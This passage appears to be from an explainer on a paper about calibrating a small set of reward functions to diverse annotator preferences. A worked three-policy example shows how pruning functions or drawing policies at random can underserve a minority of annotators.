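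A small $k$ can still leave out a minority. In the running example, 60% of annotators prefer policy A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. Three functions, one per type, reproduce these splits exactly. If the developer drops the type-c function and gives its weight to type b, only the last split changes, from 90% to 100%. The average squared error is $0.1^2/3\approx0.003$, so she might well stop at two functions. The paper also proves that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population while increasing calibration error by only a limited amount. The type-c function would be the first candidate for removal, since it disagrees with 70% of the population's judgements, compared with 30% for the type-a function.

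Even a perfectly calibrated set of functions may leave out some people's favourite policy. The same three splits would arise if half the population ranked the policies A, B, C, 40% ranked them B, C, A, and 10% ranked them A, C, B. A set of functions with these rankings is perfectly calibrated, but none of them puts C first. The paper acknowledges that pairwise comparisons cannot settle such questions.

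How well the method protects the worst-off also depends on how the developer uses the finished set. The paper suggests training one policy for each function, then either showing users several responses, letting each user pick a policy, or drawing a policy at random according to the weights. With three functions in the running example, a random draw gives the type-c annotator an average reward of 0.17, less than she would get under policy B. If she can pick her own policy, she gets 0.5.
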